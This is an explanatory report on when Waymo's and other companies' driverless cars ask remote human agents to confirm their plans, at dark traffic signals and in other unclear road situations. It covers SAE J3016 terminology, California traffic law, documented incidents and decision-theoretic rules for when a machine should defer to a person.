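# When driverless cars ask a human: confirmation checks at dark traffic signals and in other unclear road situations

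## What is a confirmation check?

A confirmation check is a request from a driverless car for a person elsewhere to confirm its interpretation of a scene or the action it plans to take. The person views the scene through the car's cameras and answers, while the car continues to steer and brake itself. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, uses these checks at dark signals, which are traffic lights that show no colour, usually because their power has failed. The practice became widely known on 20 December 2025, when a blackout in San Francisco led to more requests than Waymo's staff could answer in time.

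When a Waymo car comes to a junction where the traffic lights are out, it treats the junction as a four-way stop, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, which the company published a few days after the blackout. In the US, a four-way stop is a junction with a stop sign on every approach, where drivers stop and then go in the order they arrived. The car stops at the line, detects other vehicles and pedestrians with its sensors, works out whose turn it is, and forms a plan, such as crossing once the van on the left has gone. Often it then simply crosses, but Waymo says it "may occasionally request a confirmation check" first, to make sure of the safest choice.

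The request goes to a remote assistance agent, one of a team that Waymo calls "fleet response". Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes the agent's screen, which shows live pictures from the car's exterior cameras beside a three-dimensional drawing of what the car has detected. The agent can rewind the pictures to see what happened a moment earlier. Waymo's account of the blackout does not give the wording of the question at a dark signal, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, has published the wording of a different check. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) records that in Austin in January 2026, a Waymo car that had stopped for a bus sent the agent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent wrongly answered "No".

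While the request is open, the car keeps monitoring the junction. The scene may clear up by itself, and Waymo claims that its cars resolve the vast majority of such situations without assistance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median one-way connection delay at about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad, so nearly all of any longer wait must be the time an agent needs to become free, look and decide. When the answer arrives, the software compares it with what the sensors show. The car crosses if the two agree, but it may stay where it is if the way no longer looks safe, whatever the agent has answered.

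### The vocabulary of the standard

Engineers and regulators take most of their terms in this area from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, published by the engineering association SAE International. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The April 2021 edition is current. The International Organization for Standardization publishes a technically equivalent text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which the British standards catalogue listed as current but under review in September 2026. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a revision project with the same title that began in August 2023.

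J3016 defines an *automated driving system* as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. That task covers everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, braking, accelerating, noticing and classifying what is on the road, responding to it, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It doesn't include choosing the destination or when to travel. Waymo calls its automated driving system the Waymo Driver.

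The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which the makers designed the system to work. It can include places, weather, hours of the day and road features such as visible lane markings. Under J3016, a car can ask for help while still inside its domain. In one of the standard's examples of remote help, a car comes across unannounced road works inside its domain. A dark signal is presumably inside Waymo's domain too, since the company has given its cars a rule for it.

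When a car cannot or should not continue its trip, it should reach a *minimal risk condition*, which J3016 defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Parking off the road meets this definition, but stopping in the lane may also meet it, even if the car blocks a junction. A car waiting at the line for an answer is still trying to complete its trip, so the wait is more naturally read as a pause in ordinary driving. It becomes a minimal risk condition only if the system abandons the trip.

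Who has to bring about that state is the main difference between Level 3 and Level 4. At *Level 3* the system does all the driving within its domain, but a person must stand ready to take over. Suppose a Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams comes upon a crash scene it cannot handle. It issues a "request to intervene", goes on driving for at least several seconds, and the person then takes the wheel. At *Level 4* nobody has this duty. The system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, even if every human being involved is asleep. (Level 5 is the same without any limit on the domain.)

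The NTSB notes that Waymo classifies its system as Level 4. A confirmation check is therefore not a "request to intervene" as J3016 defines the term, because the agent has no duty to take over the driving and the car must be able to stop safely if no answer comes. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what the designers intended, so poor performance on the road does not lower it. J3016 classifies systems but sets no requirements for them, so a Level 4 label does not indicate how safe a car is.

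### Four ways for a person to be involved

People who argue about whether "a human is really driving" these cars often have different humans in mind. There are at least four.

A safety driver sits in the car during testing, watches the road and the system, and takes over when something goes wrong. The driverless service this report covers has no safety driver.

In *remote driving*, a person elsewhere steers, brakes or accelerates the car in real time. Under J3016, the remote driver has authority to overrule the automated system, and remote driving does not count as driving automation. Waymo denies that its service relies on remote drivers. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that the Chinese operators Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide do drive cars remotely, while Amazon's Zoox works much as Waymo does, but we have no other source for this. SAE International avoids the popular term "teleoperation"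 because writers use it so inconsistently. The Cyprus Mail, for example, used it for both remote monitoring and remote control in its report on the blackout.

*Remote assistance* is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a car, which continues to drive itself. *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (SAE International, 2021) lists the added definitions of remote support among the main changes in that year's edition. The help is "event-driven", meaning that it starts with a particular difficulty. For this reason, Waymo rejects the comparison with airline dispatchers, who follow a flight from beginning to end, whereas Waymo's agents do not continuously monitor any car.

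The last form of help is roadside retrieval, in which someone goes to the car and drives it away manually. Waymo has a Roadside Assistance team for cars that have stopped and cannot resume driving, but the person who moves the car doesn't have to be an employee. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who got into a stopped Waymo and moved it out of the way.

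A confirmation check is a form of remote assistance, and J3016 gives an example very close to one. A Level 4 car stops because an object in its lane seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed, but the car still does the driving.

Remote assistance can go further than this. At road works, a Waymo agent might say which lane a crooked row of cones is meant to close, tell the car to use a particular lane, or, in the hardest cases, draw a suggested path. J3016 counts even drawing a path as assistance, provided the automated system does the driving. A confirmation check requires less help than these because the car already has an answer and the human only has to check it.

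The check fits the definition awkwardly in one respect. J3016 describes help for a system that meets a situation it "cannot manage". A car that has a rule for dark signals and a plan for crossing this one seems able to manage, and the agent gives it a second opinion. I think most engineers would agree that the category is still the right one, but the definition was written with stuck cars in mind, and a car may ask for confirmation simply to be careful.

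The line between assistance and driving is less firm than the two definitions suggest. Philip Koopman, who teaches computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a person can be a driver without having an accelerator, since "one additional input" is enough. He also sees a case for saying that the car drops to Level 2 while it waits for help. J3016 lends some support to his first point, because its list of driving tasks includes recognising and classifying objects. An agent who tells a car that a bus has no active signals is classifying an object, and the car may move as a result.

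SAE International, by contrast, stipulates that in remote assistance the system performs the complete driving task even while a person helps it. It also does not count someone as a driver for merely creating conditions that the system takes into account, such as a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that a stop sign no longer applies. Much therefore depends on whether the car really evaluates the answer. Waymo describes its agents' answers as advice that the system can use or reject, and Waymo (2025) insists that the car is "in control of the vehicle at all times".

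SAE International strongly discourages the word "control" in this context, because lawyers, engineers and the public each mean something different by it. Whether the software can reject a person's answer is a clearer test, but it is hard to apply from outside. In Austin, the car set off after the mistaken "No" while the bus still had its stop arms out. This proves that a wrong answer can override what is in plain view of the cameras, but one case doesn't prove that the software accepts every answer.

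### Why a company would build it in

Remote assistance is now an ordinary part of running driverless cars. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme affiliated with SAE International, published guidance on training and assessing remote assistants. AVSC (2026) describes their work as an important function at Levels 4 and 5. The testing company TÜV SÜD has audited Waymo's remote assistance programme and, according to Waymo, found its practices in line with an earlier guide from the consortium. This explains why cars have agents to call, but not why a car that already has a plan should call one.

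Waymo set up the confirmation protocols "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment", according to its account of the blackout. The company does not say when that period was, but its reasoning is easy to infer. A wrong move into a junction can end in a collision, whereas an unnecessary question delays a passenger by a few seconds. With few cars on the road there are few questions, so an agent is probably free to take the next one. Each answer may also show whether the car had read the situation correctly, which is useful to know when the system has little experience.

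Missy Cummings, who directs the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University and once advised the federal road safety regulator, sees the role of remote agents differently from Waymo. In a news report carried by the Cyprus Mail, she said the whole point of remote operations is to have humans there when the system does not respond as it should. On her view, the agents are a backup against failure, and that backup must still work when many cars fail at once. On Waymo's view, they supply context to a car that can manage without them. If a confirmation check is only a second opinion, a company can drop it once it trusts the car's judgment, but it cannot so easily drop a check that serves as a backup.

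The trade-off in asking for confirmation checks also changes with the size of the fleet. Waymo found the checks effective in smaller outages, and after the blackout it announced that it was refining them to match its current scale. Its operations had grown quickly. In May 2024 its cars were covering tens of thousands of miles a day without a safety driver. By the end of 2025 the company had more than 2,500 vehicles, according to the Cyprus Mail, and served the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, metropolitan Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. A software recall that Waymo reported on 10 December 2025 covered 3,067 vehicles, a higher number that may include cars not in service. On 17 February 2026 Waymo put its fleet at 3,000 vehicles, which each week drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides. About 70 agents worldwide were on duty at a time to answer the cars' requests.

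## Which road situations make a driverless car ask for help?

Waymo does not appear to have published a list of the situations in which its cars ask for help. The public evidence is a few examples in Waymo's documents, one prompt from a federal investigation, and many reports of cars that stopped for reasons nobody outside the company can check. Philip Koopman said in Hürriyet Daily News' *San Francisco power outage exposes limits of self-driving* that developers usually program driverless cars to stop and ask for remote assistance when unsure.

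The situations can be sorted by what is unclear. Sometimes the software cannot classify what the sensors detect, such as whether a school bus's lights are flashing. Sometimes it has classified everything correctly, but the next move depends on other people, as when several drivers reach a dark junction together. In other cases a person or an object overrides the usual rule, for example when an officer waves traffic through a red light. Flood water or a fire may also make the road unusable. Several of these problems can occur at one junction. At a dark signal, the car has to recognise that the signal has failed, take its turn among other drivers, and perhaps obey a police officer who arrives later.

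### When the car cannot tell what it is seeing

The best-documented case of a car asking what it was looking at is the school-bus prompt from Austin. Drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing, and the car asked whether they were. A month earlier, Waymo had issued a software recall because some of its cars had passed stopped school buses, as Jacobs reported in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*.

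A dark signal is similarly ambiguous, because a working signal can look much the same on camera with low sun behind it or a tall van in front. The car should stop and then cross in turn if the signal has failed, but doing so when glare is hiding a red light means driving in front of traffic that has a green.

Waymo's cars compare their sensor readings with a detailed map, according to Jacobs, so the software presumably has a record of the signal at that corner even when no light is visible. A human driver who doesn't know the area may miss a dead signal at night. But the map cannot show whether the signal has power.

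There is good evidence that driverless cars ask for help at dark signals. In a January filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which authorises driverless taxi services in the state, Waymo (2026) wrote that a car may ask an agent to verify that it is "safe and appropriate to proceed". The company also has internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about non-functioning signals, so it evidently counts these requests separately.

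How often the cars ask is less clear. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) described the cars as making the check "in cases of dark traffic lights", which sounds like a fixed rule. Waymo says they ask only in "some cases" and claims that they confidently recognise inactive signals "in most contexts". It gives no examples of the remaining contexts. Glare and blocked views are plausible examples, but that is an inference.

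### The rule for dark signals

Under section 21800(d) of the California Vehicle Code, reproduced in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21800*, a driver who approaches a junction where the signals are not working must stop, and may then proceed with caution when it is safe. If two vehicles enter from different roads at the same time, the driver on the left gives way to the one on the right. The *California Driver’s Handbook*, from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, gives a simpler version, in which drivers stop as if there were stop signs in all directions and then go cautiously when it is safe.

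This rule is close to the one for a four-way stop, but it differs at T-junctions. If two cars enter a T-junction at the same moment while its signals are dark, the driver on the road that ends must give way to the driver on the road that continues, even when approaching from the right. The code makes no such exception for junctions with stop signs on every approach, where the driver on the left gives way. Software that treated a dark T-junction like one with stop signs would therefore sometimes yield to the wrong car. Section 21800 also does not cover left turns across oncoming traffic. The California DMV tells drivers making these turns to give way to any approaching vehicle that is close enough to be dangerous.

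A flashing signal, unlike a dark one, still gives drivers an instruction. Drivers must treat flashing red as a stop sign under section 21457(a) (Public.Law, *Vehicle Code section 21457*). They may continue with caution through flashing yellow, without stopping, under section 21457(b) (FindLaw, *California Code, Vehicle Code*).

A faulty signal typically flashes red for one road and yellow for the other, according to JUSTICENTER's *What to Do at an Intersection With Flashing Lights*, a legal guide for Californian drivers. A driver facing red must then stop, while cross traffic may keep moving. For power cuts, Cal OES's *When the Power is Off, Treat Signals as Stop Signs*, a notice from the state's emergency office, warns that signals may go dark or change to flashing red, and tells drivers to treat flashing red as an all-way stop. A driver who applied that advice when the other road had flashing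 yellow would wrongly expect cross traffic to stop. A car often cannot see which colour the other road has, because signals face the traffic they control.

Partial failures are harder still. Section 21800 covers "inoperative" signals but does not define the word. If one of three signals facing a driver is dead, the driver can follow the other two. But if every signal on one road is dead while the cross road still has a green, a driver who stops and then proceeds as if at an all-way stop will pull out in front of people who have no reason to wait. A signal stuck on red is a different problem because it is lit but not working properly.

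Other states have dealt with some of these cases. Florida Senate's *Vehicle approaching intersection in which traffic lights are inoperative* (2009) has a separate provision for intersections where only some of the lights have failed. New York State Senate's *Traffic-control signals; malfunction* (2014) applies to any signal that is "out of service or otherwise malfunctioning", which seems to include one stuck on red. Colorado's law, in Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 42-4-612*, also covers pedestrian signals that stay on "Don't Walk" for several cycles.

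The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2761* (2018) would have amended section 21800 for drivers at traffic-actuated signals, which change when they detect a vehicle, but the bill never got out of committee. A company that runs cars in several states has to give them the right rule for each. A second opinion would also be particularly useful at a half-failed signal, though no public document shows a Waymo car asking about such a signal.

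### Taking turns on a wide road

Once the car knows that the signal is dead, it has to work out when to go. Four-way stops work well at small junctions with one lane in each direction, where drivers can see each other and remember who came first. If two vehicles tie, the law gives priority to the one on the right. If four arrive together, one on each side, every driver has someone on the right, so the rule has them all wait. People resolve this by waving to each other or edging forward. Where two roads with three lanes in each direction meet, a dozen vehicles may be waiting at the front, and the order is hard for anyone to track.

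Crossing a wide road also takes longer. If a car must travel 25 metres to clear six lanes and accelerates gently at 2 metres per second squared, it needs five seconds. In that time, a driver approaching on the cross road at 30 miles an hour covers about 67 metres. The car must therefore judge, before it sets off, whether a driver more than 60 metres away will stop. That driver may not have noticed the dead signal, especially at night, when a power cut may have put out the street lights too. The California DMV tells drivers never to assume that others will give way. A car that follows this advice strictly may wait a long time for a gap.

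Pedestrians make the wait longer. Their signals are dark too, so they cross when they can, and drivers must let them. The Drive's *Waymos Just Gave Up* quotes a passenger who got out of a stationary car during the San Francisco blackout and walked the rest of the way. He thought the car "just didn't know what to do" because so many people were crossing, but he had no way to check. In a traffic jam, the far side of a junction is often full, so a car may have to wait even when its turn comes. California prohibits drivers from entering a junction without enough space to get completely across.

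Driverless cars probably ask for help in deciding whose turn it is to go. The question of whether it is "safe and appropriate" to cross seems to cover other traffic as well as the signal. Waymo also told the commission that some of the long stops during the blackout may have been caused by erratic drivers, heavier traffic or routine conditions such as a congested merge. These were stoppage events, which California defines as stops of 120 seconds or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. But Waymo argues that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car needed help. The figures therefore cannot show how often a car asked whose turn it was.

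### When a person or an object overrides the rule

When the signals are out at a busy junction, police may direct traffic by hand. Drivers must then follow the officer, whatever the signal shows. Cal OES tells drivers that instructions from emergency personnel take priority over flashing red lights, and New York's rule for broken signals exempts drivers whom a police officer directs to proceed.

Manual traffic control is difficult for software because the instructions are gestures. The car has to recognise that the person has authority, work out which vehicles a gesture is for, and remember the gesture until the person gives another. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a crash in May 2026 in which a Waymo car stopped for an officer but moved off after cross traffic blocked its view of the officer.

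San Francisco's firefighters have a procedure for directing driverless cars, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing by the city's transport agency. They first try hand signals. If these fail, they try to reach the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may release control to a firefighter, who drives the car away.

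Police in Austin use a cruder method. They knock on the window of an empty car so that it calls support, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a *Fast Company* investigation. In both cities, the officer or firefighter starts the documented conversation. It is reasonable to suppose that cars also ask agents about gestures they cannot interpret, but these records do not show it.

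The evidence is better for cones and other objects. Waymo's example of the crooked row of cones shows that its cars get help with this. The empty bag in J3016 is only an illustration, so it does not prove that any company's cars ask about blocked lanes. A car may also fail to ask when it should. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway lanes that crews had closed with cones.

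### When the road may be unusable

Sometimes the car should not continue along the road. In 2026, a Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas. Waymo filed a recall, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reported that the company also temporarily suspended service while its engineers worked on the problem.

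Flood water is hard for both software and remote agents to assess because the danger depends largely on depth, which a camera cannot see. An agent looking at the same pictures as the car may be no better able to judge it. A weather warning or road closure notice would probably be more useful. Cars may well ask for help when they detect standing water and cannot assess it, but this is an inference. The published accounts of the San Antonio incident do not mention any request for help. The car drove into the water, which suggests that its software did not treat the water as a reason to stop.

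Fires and other emergencies can also make a street unusable. For instance, a car could drive over a fire hose, but it might damage the hose or cut off the water. A human agent should be able to recognise a hose easily, but again there is no public record of a car asking about one.

San Francisco's dispatchers often try to warn companies about an emergency scene before a car needs to ask for help, by sending messages telling them to avoid the area. These messages do not always work. According to SFMTA, dispatchers sent several on 8 June 2025 but still had to call Waymo's hotline for emergency services five times, spending 38 minutes on the calls without getting an effective response.

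### San Francisco's early records of unexpected stops

San Francisco had been collecting reports of stationary driverless cars for years before the blackout. SFMTA's *Protest of Waymo LLC Tier 3 Advice Letter (0001)* (2023), sent to the commission that January, dates the problem to late May 2022, when managers in the emergency department began to notice 911 calls about driverless cars blocking traffic lanes. The stops seemed to last from several minutes to hours. Some callers had seen other drivers go onto the pavement to get past. Others complained that a car had signalled one way while moving the other.

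Most of the reports up to December 2022 concerned Cruise, a General Motors company that later shut down. The city cautioned that Waymo may have driven better or may simply have driven fewer miles without a safety driver. December 2022 had the most incidents of any month since Cruise received permission for a limited commercial service. The true number of incidents was probably much higher than the number reported, because most happened late at night, when few people were around to see them, and many witnesses would not have thought to call 911.

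The stops were concentrated on important streets, including bus routes, cycle routes and the 12 per cent of streets that account for more than 68 per cent of crashes with severe or fatal injuries.

At that time the state collected no data on such stops. San Francisco asked the commission to require companies to report the place and duration of each one, along with the miles they had driven, so that anyone could work out the rate of stops per mile. The city mainly wanted to know how much of the street network the cars were blocking, and it did not ask for the cause of each stop. As a result, the early records cannot show whether a car stopped because of an unreadable signal, an officer's gesture or a software fault, or whether it asked for help. By August 2023, when the commission approved full commercial service, the city's transport and fire officials had flagged dozens of reports of cars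 coming to a standstill, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

### New situations in 2026

Waymo's growth has brought its cars into more unfamiliar situations. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, citing the *New York Times*, put the fleet at nearly 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas, about five times its earlier size. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that the cars kept meeting situations they had no script for.

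A larger fleet meets rare situations more often. If a situation arises once in every ten million miles, a fleet that drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in February 2026, would meet it about every two and a half weeks. A fleet one-tenth the size would meet it about twice a year. Expanding to new cities also adds new kinds of situations, because roads, weather and local customs differ.

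On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks. When they tried to leave, Waymo cars blocked junctions, and some people were stuck behind them for over three hours. About a dozen Waymo cars were caught in the jam, according to SlashGear, and some ran out of battery. Waymo told Gazetteer SF, for its article *Take me Waymo, I’m home*, that unplanned road closures had contributed to the congestion. A remote agent can tell a car that a road is closed, but this helps little when the car has no other way out.

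Two other Waymo cars drove into fireworks that weekend. One, carrying a passenger, entered a junction in the North Beach district and knocked over a large lit firework in the middle of the road. The other, which was empty, caught fire. Most human drivers would have recognised the danger immediately, so an agent could probably have given a useful answer. It is unclear from the reports whether either car asked for help.

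Police in Austin have also encountered driverless cars that failed to recognise funeral processions or entered areas the police had closed, according to records summarised by GSMinfo. A funeral procession can be hard for software to recognise because every vehicle in it may look normal. A driver has to infer that the vehicles belong together from how they move or from small signs such as flags.

Waymo calls unusual situations like these "edge cases", but a federal regulator wrote in a July 2026 letter, quoted by Entrepreneur, that "emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". San Francisco's fire department receives an average of 507 calls a day, according to SFMTA. Not all of them lead to a blocked street, but a large fleet that works there day and night will routinely come across fire engines and closed lanes.

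## How does the car decide when to ask?

A driverless car in an unclear situation can proceed, stay where it is, or ask a remote assistance agent. Proceeding may cause a collision, and staying put may block the road. Asking takes time, and the answer may be wrong. The companies describe only in general terms how their cars choose, but theory about when a machine should pass a question to a person is much older than driverless taxis.

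### The reject option and learning to defer

Some of the earliest work was on machines that read characters. A smudged mark might be a 3 or an 8, and a machine that has to pick one will often be wrong. C. K. Chow studied machines that could decline to answer, an ability engineers call a *reject option*. Researchers still cite Chow's papers, for instance in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025). Chow's rule compares how bad a mistake is with how bad it is to decline. If misreading a character is 50 times as bad as passing it to a clerk, the machine should pass it on whenever the chance of a mistake is above 2%.

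This version of the rule sets a fixed penalty for asking the clerk and ignores the clerk's own mistakes. Later research on *learning to defer* takes the person's abilities into account. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a model that either makes a prediction or hands the decision to an expert, and that adapts to that expert. A car that worked this way would ask about a fire hose, which an agent can judge from the pictures, but perhaps not about the depth of flood water.

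Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, applied a similar idea to a robot exploring tunnels. Robots usually call for help when they cross a fixed threshold. In the comparison system, the robot called if it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new in 10 seconds. The researchers' own system learned from 134 simulated missions to predict how well the robot would do alone and how much a person's help would improve its performance. It asked for help when that help was likely to be worth the interruption. In simulation and in a study with real users, the robot explored more efficiently and raised fewer unnecessary alerts. But the training rewarded the robot for covering new ground, whereas a car must above all avoid hitting anyone.

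### A simple rule for asking

The choice between proceeding and asking depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that proceeding is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *e* the chance that the agent misses the error, and *W* the cost of waiting for an answer. Proceeding has an expected cost of *pL*. Asking costs *W*, plus *peL* for the errors that the agent fails to catch. Asking is therefore better than proceeding when

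*p*(1 − *e*)*L* > *W*

If the agent never misses an error, *e* is zero and the car should ask when *p* is greater than *W*/*L*, which is Chow's rule again. The formula leaves out some drawbacks of asking. For example, an agent may hold back a car that had the right plan, and a needless question may keep another car waiting.

As an invented example, suppose the penalty is 1 for each second of waiting and 10,000 for a wrong move, and the agent misses one error in five. If the answer takes 15 seconds, *W* is 15 and the car should ask whenever the chance of error is above 15/8,000, or about 0.19%. If the answer takes half an hour, *W* is 1,800 and the threshold rises to 22.5%.

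These figures are illustrative and do not mean that a car should accept a one-in-five risk of hitting a pedestrian. A serious collision is far worse than 10,000 seconds of delay, which is less than three hours. If the loss is raised to 1,000,000 seconds, the two thresholds fall to about 0.0019% and 0.225%. The second is still 120 times the first, because its wait is 120 times as long.

A threshold that engineers set when answers come in seconds is therefore wrong when answers take half an hour. If a car has a 1% chance of error and the original loss of 10,000 applies, proceeding has an expected loss of 100. Asking has a loss of 35 if the answer comes in 15 seconds, so the car should ask. If the answer takes half an hour, the loss from asking rises to 1,820, but a car that still uses the 0.19% threshold will ask anyway.

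*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) works out how such a threshold should depend on the backlog when a language model can either answer a question itself or send it to a queue of human experts. The best policy is to send a question only when the expected loss from a wrong answer exceeds the loss from asking, which includes the delay to later questions. In tests on medical exam questions, taking account of the queue made no difference when the experts cleared each question before the next one arrived, but it became essential once questions piled up. The analysis assumes that the experts are always right, which is not true of Waymo's agents.

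A long wait can also make the answer out of date. *LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists driving questions whose correct answer may change while the operator is thinking. When a car asks whether a gap is large enough for a left turn, the right answer may be "Go" at first and "Wait" a moment later. The researchers' system shows the operator how the risk of collision changes with delay, and the car's planner rejects commands that are out of date. In a driving simulator, this cut collisions by a factor of up to nearly nine compared with a system that ignored delay, though the human delay was also simulated.

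In the rule, old answers raise *e* as well as *W*. How quickly an answer goes out of date depends on the question. An agent's confirmation that a signal has no power will probably still be true in ten minutes, but a confirmation that it is safe to cross may be false within seconds. Waymo's question at a dark signal, whether it is "safe and appropriate to proceed", seems to be partly of the second kind.

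### When staying put is better

If the car has already stopped safely, it must also compare asking with staying put. Let *S* be the loss from staying put until the situation clears up. Asking is better only if *W* + *peL* is less than *S*.

The Waymo car in Austin had already stopped for the school bus when it asked. Suppose it estimated a 50% chance that moving would be wrong, and that the bus would leave within a minute, so that *S* is 60. With the earlier numbers and a 15-second answer, the expected loss is 5,000 for proceeding, 1,015 for asking and 60 for staying put. Asking is better than proceeding but much worse than waiting for the bus to leave, because when moving would be wrong, one answer in five still sends the car past the children. On these figures, asking is the best choice only if the chance of error is between about 0.19% and 2.25%. Below that range the car should go, and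 above it the car should stay put.

A dark signal is different because the power may be out for hours. If staying put means blocking a lane for two hours, *S* is 7,200, and asking is better than staying even when the answer takes half an hour. The car then only has to choose between asking and proceeding.

A driverless car that stops may create problems for other people. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reviews incidents with driverless cars and finds that many required first responders to contact remote assistance or disable the self-driving system by hand. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others during the San Francisco blackout, so particular cars might have to move before others could. The disruption caused by one waiting car can therefore depend on where the rest of the fleet is, which a rule for a single car does not take into account.

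Sometimes a car can find out more without asking an agent. *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) proposes a controller that probes other drivers' intentions with small moves, as people do when they edge forward at a four-way stop. It predicts how much a move would reveal, and shifts from probing to completing the manoeuvre as further information becomes less valuable. This would help at a dark junction if the car is unsure only whose turn it is, but not if it can't tell whether the signal is dead or hidden by glare.

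### Can the car trust its own estimate?

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of *p*. An estimate is *calibrated* if events happen as often as the software predicts. For example, if the software gives each of 10,000 decisions a 1% chance of error, about 100 should be wrong. At the 0.19% threshold, only about 19 should be wrong, so engineers need a large number of decisions to check the estimate. They can easily collect that many at ordinary junctions, but not at half-failed signals or funeral processions.

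A badly calibrated car may fail to ask when it most needs to. Suppose the software estimates the chance of error at 0.1% when it is actually 5%. The car proceeds without asking, at an expected cost of 500, whereas asking would have cost 115 if the answer took 15 seconds. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier findings that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are significantly wrong.

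According to Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a model may be likely to make a mistake for at least two reasons. The first, which they call ambiguity, is that the available information does not settle the answer. For example, if glare keeps the picture from showing whether a light is red, more training will not help. The second is novelty, where the scene is very different from anything in the training data, as a large lit firework in the middle of a junction might be.

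Calibration tends to fail in novel scenes because the confidence figure usually comes from the same model that makes the prediction. If the model was trained on thousands of glare-affected signals, its confidence figures for them may be realistic. It was not trained on anything like the firework, so it may misread it with high confidence. A separate program can compare each scene with the training data and flag any that differ too much. But Hendrickx and colleagues note that such a filter often performs worse than it could because it does not use information from the prediction model.

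Better data is hard to collect. In the system that Saketos and colleagues studied, the software learns whether it was right only when it asks an expert. If it becomes too confident about one type of question, it stops asking about that type and never discovers its errors. Their solution is for the software to assume the worst until it has enough expert answers, so it asks more often at the beginning. Waymo set up confirmation checks during its early deployment, which is consistent with this approach, though the company may not have reasoned this way. A car company has an advantage because its engineers can also review recordings of junctions that the car crossed without asking.

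### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

Engineers can also set a threshold even if the software's confidence figures are not calibrated. In one method, *conformal prediction*, they take past scenes where the right action is known and record how much confidence the software gave that action. They then find a cut-off that the right action would have passed in, say, 99% of those scenes. In a new scene, if only one action passes the cut-off, the car takes it, and if several pass, the car asks.

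With 999 past scenes and a 99% target, the cut-off is the tenth-lowest confidence that the software gave to a right action. If that cut-off is 7%, a car that gives 95% to crossing and 5% to waiting keeps only crossing, so it crosses. If it instead gives 80% to crossing and 20% to waiting, it keeps both options and asks.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) used this approach for robots whose actions a language model plans. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends it to teams, where a robot with more than one remaining action can ask another robot or a person. The approach is attractive because it guarantees that the remaining actions will include the right one at least as often as the user specifies.

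The guarantee assumes exchangeability. Roughly, the new scene must be like another draw from the same pile as the past scenes, so that their order makes no difference. A city-wide outage breaks this assumption because signals are dark at many junctions, the street lights may be out too, and drivers behave differently.

If dark signals made up one in 1,000 of the past scenes, the method could exclude the right action at every dark signal and still meet its 99% target overall. If half the junctions then lost power, it could fail at about half of all junctions. Researchers are working on versions that relax the assumption, and *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023) cites one of these. Even if the guarantee held, it would limit only how often the method excludes the right action, not how many requests the cars make. An outage that left many cars with two plausible actions would cause all of them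 to send requests to the agents at once.

### What the companies have published

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how often their vehicles used remote assistance. All seven refused to tell him, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). In their letters, the companies describe what prompts a request for help but give no threshold, formula or rate of requests per mile.

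Companies describe the trigger for asking differently. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, gives an unusual road closure as an example and says that if nobody answers, the truck will carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility's letter refers to choices that may take the car outside its "pre-approved driving behavior", which sounds more like a fixed boundary than an estimate of probability. Motional's cars stop in ambiguous or novel situations and send the agent a proposed plan.

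Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. It credits the drop to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. But these are shares of all interactions, so they do not show whether its cars now ask less often overall.

Waymo says in its letter that a car asks when it meets an ambiguous situation in which more context may help, "even if the ADS [automated driving system] can confidently proceed". Low confidence therefore cannot be the only trigger. Under the simple rule, a confident car should ask only if waiting does very little harm. On an ordinary day that is plausibly true, since Waymo says the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds". If most requests are resolved before an agent answers, as Waymo claims, its cars probably ask early.

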